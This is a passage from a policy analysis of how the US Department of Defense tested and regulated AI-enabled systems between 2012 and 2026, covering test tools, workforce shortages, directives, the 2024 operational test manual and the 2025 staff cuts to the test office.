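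The call covered only computer vision models that classify pictures or find objects in them. It excluded models for language and autonomous agents, as well as simulation and the monitoring of models in the field. It covered only the first of the JAIC's four kinds of testing and excluded tests of system integration, of people working with AI, and of operational performance. The CDAO promised to cover the rest through other programs or in later years.

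Tools followed, and an October 2023 student project listed in MITRE's *Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) Test and Evaluation Tools* involved using or evaluating them. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides from early 2024, lists 11 tools and marks five as existing open-source software, including Armory and the XAI Toolkit. The newer ones included MORSE's RealLabel, which uses a model's answers to find pictures that people may have labelled wrongly. There was also RAVEN, a ready-made platform for teams without their own infrastructure. JATIC still focused entirely on testing models, and the CDAO still named a lack of tools for operationally realistic conditions as a key problem.

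### MLTE and RAPT

An engineer can run every tool in the factory and still not know whether the results are good enough for the system that will use the model. The Army's AI Integration Center worked on this problem with Carnegie Mellon University. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) described a process and a software library they were developing, Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE, pronounced "melt").

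First, the developers and the people who will use the model negotiate an accuracy goal. The developers work on the model until it meets that goal, and then the two sides negotiate the system's other requirements, such as robustness and computing cost. The developers write these requirements in code, and the software stores each test result with the requirement it supports.

Suppose a drone's truck detector must return a result within 0.2 seconds on the drone's own computer, but a test shows that it takes 0.31 seconds. Code called a validator compares the two figures and records a failure, which appears in the final report beside the detector's good accuracy score. Maffey and colleagues gave slow models as an example of what goes wrong when teams don't communicate. Data scientists deliver a model that is accurate enough, and no one discovers that it is too slow until integration.

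This is close to the signed agreement in a conventional test plan, on a scale that a small AI project could manage. But MLTE can only check written requirements, and it cannot determine whether their thresholds are sensible. In March 2023 the paper described it as an "initial prototype", and nobody had yet completed an empirical evaluation of it. It was almost certainly no further along at the end of 2022.

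The evidence is weaker for RAPT, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which the Applied Physics Laboratory designed for autonomous vehicles. It searches simulated runs for conditions in which a small change turns success into failure, so that testers can stage those cases on a range. Pinelis listed it in 2021 as under development. Elliott listed it in 2022 as a resource, but not among the factory's four current tools, and gave no example of its use. The same is true of a shared supply of test data that the Test Resource Management Center, the JAIC and Virginia Tech were preparing.

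### People who could test AI

The Department of Defense's *Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office Celebrates First Year* (2023) dates the CDAO's establishment to 1 June 2022. The office took over the JAIC's testing work. Neither Pinelis nor Elliott said in their talks how many test staff there were, so outsiders cannot compare that number with the hundreds of projects in the department's inventory.

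Elliott explained why the staff was hard to expand. The department was always short of testers and AI experts were in demand everywhere, so people who were both were very hard to find. FedScoop's *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation* reported that he told a symposium the department could hire AI specialists and teach them how it tests, or teach its existing testers how neural networks reach their answers. The existing testers would have to unlearn some habits. Driving a truck 5,000 miles around a track shows how reliable the truck is, he said, but this doesn't work for an autonomous vehicle. The track never changes, so the last thousand laps test the software on much the same situations as the first.

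Training had begun but did not yet meet the department's needs. Under its 2020 education strategy, the department planned to teach testers to identify the ways AI fails, and officials meant to expand such pilot courses through October 2022. The Defense Acquisition University was also adding a credential in AI testing. The National Academies committee favoured courses written by people with substantial AI and testing experience, and doubted that the Air Force could rely mainly on retraining its existing testers. It expected the service to be unable to build an AI test workforce fast enough for the next five years.

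No one could measure the shortage precisely. Several speakers told the committee that the Air Force had no baseline of its people's AI skills, especially their experience testing AI. The wider department had the same problem. In December 2023, GAO found that the Pentagon had still not assigned responsibility for the remaining steps needed to define and identify its AI workforce, such as coding the jobs in its personnel databases (Defense One, 2023).

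### Who could change things in the Air Force?

In 2022 the Air Force gave the commander of the 96th Operations Group, a test unit at Eglin Air Force Base, a second job as chief of AI test and operations in the service's own data and AI office. His group began writing courses on AI testing and building a digital copy of the ranges around Eglin. The committee called the appointment "positive and important".

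The National Academies committee also thought the appointment insufficient. Its report, *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force or the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces had the authority to make the changes AI testing needed. A group commander can improve tests at his own base, but he cannot tell an aircraft program to install equipment for recording training data or move money within the service's budget.

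Customers pay to use Eglin's ranges, so a program normally has to arrange the money well before its test. The commander told the committee that this did not suit urgent AI work. Engineers might retrain a model that is failing in the field within a week, but the money for a range test could take far longer to arrive. The Test Resource Management Center could help with technology, since it funded test research in ten areas, including autonomy and AI. But only the Air Force Research Laboratory and Edwards Air Force Base had represented the service in the center's working group on autonomy and AI.

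The National Academies committee's other main finding was that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for acquiring, integrating, testing and sustaining AI. Project Maven is only a partial exception, because it was a Defense Department project and added AI to an Air Force intelligence system already in service. The committee also reported that the Air Force had neither built the digital infrastructure for AI testing nor budgeted for it. It thought the Air Force was no further behind than most other government organisations.

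The committee wanted a general or senior civilian to become the Air Force's "champion" for AI testing. As a precedent, it cited General Ellen Pawlikowski, whom the chief of staff put in charge of Air Force experimentation after an Academies study of the subject. She set up a group that was still operating years later. May Casterline, the committee's co-chair, told Federal News Network that the Air Force had asked fairly narrow questions, but that so many offices would have to change that one person needed authority over all of them. Her case for a single authority is persuasive, but a champion would do less to solve the shortage of testers, because they would recruit from the same small pool as everyone else.

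### Plans without a price

GAO's February 2022 report found that the department had at least one effort under way to address each of the main obstacles to AI that GAO had identified, from scarce data to distrust among users. Most of these efforts were new or due within two years, so GAO judged it too soon to say whether they worked. GAO put the JAIC's investment in such efforts at about $610 million for fiscal years 2019 to 2021. That is almost exactly the center's total budget for those three years, so it doesn't show how much the center spent on testing.

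The second report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2022), examined nine of the department's AI strategies and plans. Eight fully covered the workforce, but none fully described the resources and investments required, and four left them out. The department accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations, including one for a roadmap to complete its inventory of AI projects.

The AI inventory mattered for testing because the department could not buy the right number of test harnesses without knowing how many models needed them. The first version left out classified work, and GAO could match AI projects to only 17 of 88 major weapon systems. Officials in the research and engineering office, which oversees developmental testing, told GAO that the department was only starting to explore deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and had none in use. This is hard to reconcile with Project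 Maven, which had computer vision models in service by 2019, because almost all modern software for finding objects in video uses deep learning.

The CDAO eventually began a study with the Test Resource Management Center and the department's two main test offices to find out whether the department had enough infrastructure for testing AI. According to the National Academies, the study's main conclusion was that nobody had done an evidence-based analysis of the gaps, either by counting the programs that needed AI tests or the facilities that could run them.

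## Was anyone required to test AI in these ways?

By 2022 a program office that wanted to test a machine learning model could get a test harness, some draft guidance and perhaps a contractor. Whether anyone could require it to run the tests depended on the kind of document that covered its program. Pentagon directives set policy, instructions and manuals set the procedures for carrying it out, and all three bind the offices within their scope. Guidebooks, frameworks and playbooks are advice. A memo from the department's leaders can be binding or advisory, depending mostly on whether somebody enforces it.

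| Document | Date | Whom it bound | Testing it required for AI | Who could refuse fielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | November 2012 | Programs for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Realistic tests, and more after changes | Senior officials, for certain weapons |
| Instruction 5000.89 | November 2020 | Acquisition programs | General test rules | The official in charge of the program's milestones |
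| Defense Innovation Unit guidelines | November 2021 | The unit's own projects | Answers to a list of questions | No new power |
| Responsible AI pathway | June 2022 | Offices with assigned tasks | Work on methods and guidance | No new power |
| Revised Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | As in 2012 | As in 2012, plus the ethical principles | As in 2012 |
| Manual 5000.101 | December 2024 | Programs and their operational testers | Withheld data, whole-system tests, monitoring | No new power, but the director rules on some exceptions |
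| Developmental test guidebook | February 2025 | Nobody | Nothing | No new power |

### Weapons

Directive 3000.09 dates from 21 November 2012, more than four years before Project Maven. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, as well as less independent weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the department wanted to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

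The testing clause required developers to rigorously verify and validate a weapon's hardware and software and to run realistic developmental and operational tests. If they changed the weapon after its initial operational test, they had to check that the change had not degraded its critical safety features. Applied strictly to a learned model, this rule requires testing again after every retraining.

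Some autonomous weapons also needed approval from a small group of senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. But in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through this review, according to Breaking Defense (2023), so nobody had used it to refuse one. Either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to need the review, or the department had waived it. The deputy secretary could waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need.

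The directive also left out most of the AI the department was buying. It covered a truck detector inside a missile but not the same detector on an analyst's workstation, even if a commander later ordered a strike on the trucks it found.

### Everything else

The general rules in Instruction 5000.89 covered far more systems. A program had to plan and run tests and retest material upgrades, whether its software was learned or hand-written. The instruction left the choice of methods largely to the program, so a program office could probably satisfy it without withholding data from a vendor or scoring performance in snow separately from performance in desert.

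The National Academies committee found "myriad" department-level instructions, directives and policies on testing, but most were not specific to AI. It also found little direction on what to do when developmental and operational testing of an AI system run together. The committee reported in 2023 that the operational test director had still issued no formal department-wide guidance on AI. A joint Air Force and MIT group was writing a test guidebook, but the Air Force did not intend it as official policy.

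The department's leaders had also issued a good deal of guidance that was less binding. On 26 May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense sent a memo with six tenets of responsible AI, which included verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who later directed a Government Accountability Office audit of AI projects, said of the memo, "it's not a department instruction". She added that the people building AI tools understood the tenets to be important. Both remarks appear in KJZZ's public radio report *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

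That November the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys prototypes from commercial companies, published guidelines for its own AI projects as a set of worksheets for planning, development and deployment. One question was whether a team had defined the task, the performance measures and a baseline to compare the system with. A vendor that could not answer would have trouble with the unit, but Army program offices did not have to use the worksheets.

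The responsible AI pathway of June 2022 turned the six tenets into tasks and named an office to lead each one. Some tasks concerned test methods, guidance and tools. These tasks bound the offices that were supposed to produce the guidance, so a program manager with a model ready to field had no new requirements to meet until those offices finished.

### A detector that arrives late

A program could skip these tests without breaking a rule. Suppose the Air Force buys a workstation for watching drone video. The program passes its milestones, with a signed master plan, a developmental test and an operational test, and the workstation enters service. Three years later, a different office adds software that detects trucks in the video. The program has no milestones left to pass, so there is no deadline for signing a plan or showing an official any test results.

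Project Maven's models reached the Air Force's intelligence network outside the traditional acquisition process. The rule about material upgrades might have covered such additions, but someone first has to decide that adding a detector is a material upgrade. The office adding it has little reason to raise the question, and the test agency may not know the detector exists. Maven's staff chose to test their models, and it is hard to name an outside official who would have stopped them if they hadn't.

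### The directive of January 2023

The department revised Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, the main additions were ethical principles that new weapons programs must follow, a flowchart of the approval steps and a working group to oversee the process. Advocates and experts told the outlet that the revision imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

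The department and its critics agreed that the revised directive had changed little. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), which carries the department's announcement, describes the core of the directive as unchanged and notes that the department requires extensive testing for any weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) also said the revision was not radical, and for that reason called it an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons.

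The ethical principles were the most important addition for testing. Adding them made the department's commitment to "reliable" AI binding on one class of system, nearly three years after the department had made that commitment for all classes.

### What the operational test manual made compulsory

The Department of Defense issued its first binding, department-wide procedures for operational testing of AI on 9 December 2024, in *DoD Manual 5000.101*. The manual applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every standard acquisition route and to some unusual programs, such as missile defence.

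The manual divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on one and tune it on another. They share a third with the testers so that both score the model the same way. The testers withhold the fourth, the independent test set, from the developers. It has no examples in common with the others and has to represent operational conditions, including some that are new to the model. This makes Maven's practice of withholding data from vendors a written requirement.

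Other duties fall on particular people:

- The program manager must give operational testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and must set the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding.
- The working group that plans the tests must include experts in AI or autonomy and in the data.
- Operational testers must assess how well users can predict the system's actions and react when it does something unexpected.
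- Live-fire testers, who study how well a system survives attack, must include attacks on the AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to deceive the model.

Some of the wording is looser. Operational tests "may" examine the model by itself, but they must examine it inside the complete system, together with its users. These priorities are sensible for an operational tester if someone has already tested the model by itself, which can be done earlier and more cheaply with a test harness.

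The director's office had asked how much testing is enough, and the manual leaves that question to each operational test agency, which must define its own criteria. It suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and whether the combinations of features in the test data match those in the field. The second measure is close to the coverage measure that Lanus and Freeman worked on. The manual sets no thresholds, so two agencies could set very different standards for similar detectors and both would comply.

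The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI (models that produce text, pictures or code) until test procedures for them mature, so it would not cover the hypothetical wingman in the Have Leash study. The exclusion is reasonable because no proven procedures existed, but it means the manual has no test procedures for some of the least predictable systems.

The operational test director decides on exceptions for programs on the oversight list. For other programs, the services and the acquisition officials in charge have to enforce the manual themselves. The manual does not change who decides whether to field a system, and those officials can weigh a bad test result and still field the system.

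### Developmental testing had only advice

The developmental test office's guidebook followed in February 2025. The Department of Defense describes it as consensus-based guidance for government test teams and says it will probably need updating. The guidebook states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It recommends involving testers earlier and supplementing physical tests with mathematical proof, though RAND's team had doubted that such proofs would work on large systems. It treats AI that follows hand-written rules as "just software", for which ordinary software testing is enough.

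Programs are not required to follow any of this. More than a year later, the Department of Defense's page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, which was current in May 2026, still stated that "formally approved" policy was "not yet available" and referred testers to the guidebook. The lack of approved policy matters because an overfitted vendor model or a season missing from the data is cheapest to fix during developmental testing. By the time an operational tester finds the fault, the program has usually used most of its schedule.

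A revision of the system safety standard could eventually add a binding requirement. According to the National Academies committee, the draft of MIL-STD-882F includes a section on machine learning and an "AI criticality index" that would set how rigorous a program's software checks must be. The index will help only if the work it requires gives engineers more information about a learned model than the tasks in the 2012 edition did.

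### Half the staff

On 27 May 2025, less than six months after the manual came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office behind it to reduce its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, 2025). The office had employed 82 civilians and 12 military personnel (The Washington Times, 2025). Hegseth also ordered an end to its contractor support within seven days, though the office could request a review of contractors it considered necessary.

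The contractors were especially important for AI. They had historically filled gaps in the staff's expertise, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a watchdog group that opposed the cuts. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which had done much of the early thinking on how to test autonomy, told CBS News that it had decided to reduce its workforce but had not yet dismissed anyone.

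GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, gives the best account of the reorganisation's effects. The reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more programs than they could handle, or with programs in fields they did not know. A halt to one support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff told GAO that the loss of expertise raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls.

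The rule was in force in 2025, but the office had lost much of its capacity to check on it. The office had 173 programs on its list, or nearly four for each of its 46 people if they all worked only on oversight. These people now have to judge whether a program's independent test set represents a battlefield, which is difficult even for a specialist.

Some staff also told GAO that the services might use the middle-tier route, a faster path for prototypes and quick fielding, to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. On paper, the AI manual covers that route, which GAO described as growing.

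The Pentagon's responsible AI division was also short of staff. It received permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's account of a GAO audit published on 14 October 2026. GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the 2021 tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but the officials were describing their own work and had little reason to exaggerate its faults. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, reports that nearly half of the responsible AI implementation plan remained unfinished, though this figure is less reliable than the others.

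How quickly these memos took effect depended on who was prepared to enforce them. A memo from 2021 was still partly optional five years later, while Hegseth's memo of May 2025 took effect immediately.

### New orders in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. It also orders agencies to test and verify the AI they use. The department had until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and must now review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

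The memorandum also gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to send White House officials standard methods for testing AI, for their review. A separate plan for computing resources is to include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The update to the directive was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security, and does not seem to have been publicly announced by late October.

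Trump also ordered the agencies to make the most advanced commercial models widely available "without delay". Most of those models are generative, and the operational test manual as issued doesn't cover them. Unless the new methods fill that gap, testers will have the fewest binding procedures for the models the White House most wants adopted.

### Did testing slow fielding?

Hegseth argued in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that redundant functions in the test office, beyond those required by law, affected the department's ability to field the best systems quickly. He also expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). When he announced a new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September 2026, he said that "the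 pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

There is a serious argument against delaying systems for testing, because a truck detector that arrives a year late has missed a year of convoys, and testers rarely have to answer for that. In a memo of 28 September on defences against drones, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth wrote that commanders should weigh the risk of delay along with the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request must now justify that in a signed explanation, and officials must grant interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk. The memo is not about AI as such, and it still relies on tests.

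The argument is weaker as an explanation of what held back AI. Very little of the department's AI in 2018–2022 went through formal operational testing, so such testing can't have delayed most of it. The prospect of formal testing may have kept some projects off the standard route, which would be a real drawback, though hard to measure. For weapons in general, the director's office rejected only a handful of test plans in fiscal 2022. That doesn't suggest obstruction, though it doesn't prove that waits were short. Full production can start even if the director's report is unfavourable.

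Former senior officials thought the cuts to the Pentagon's test office might speed up fielding but lose the department an independent judge, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous" in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

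The more specific complaint was that AI testing had never been ready. In March 2025, two months before the cuts, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Safe and Effective*. It recommended turning principles such as "equitable" into performance figures that testers could assess, and giving testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools. It also recommended that contracts require vendors to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not face "hidden AI". The recommendations imply that the department had too little of each of these, or none, five years after it adopted the principles.

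CNAS wanted the department to revise its test safety policies as well as do more testing, because no pilot is at risk when an uncrewed aircraft crashes. Relaxing such rules would save time without losing any evidence about whether the system works, and it is a better way to speed up testing than having fewer people read the results.

Jack Shanahan, who had run both Maven and the JAIC, takes the same view. Puresource News, a minor website, quoted him in June 2026 as warning that speed without proper testing risks catastrophe. His record is stronger evidence than the quotation, because he gave the JAIC a test directorate from the start, even after running a project as urgent as Maven.

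Congress may go further in favouring speed. A Senate defence bill for fiscal 2027 would create a robotics and autonomous systems command with its own budget line and operational test authority, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Only the Senate version included the provision. If it becomes law, one commander would be responsible both for getting autonomous systems to the troops and for testing whether they work. Maven's staff had the same two responsibilities, but this commander's would cover weapons.
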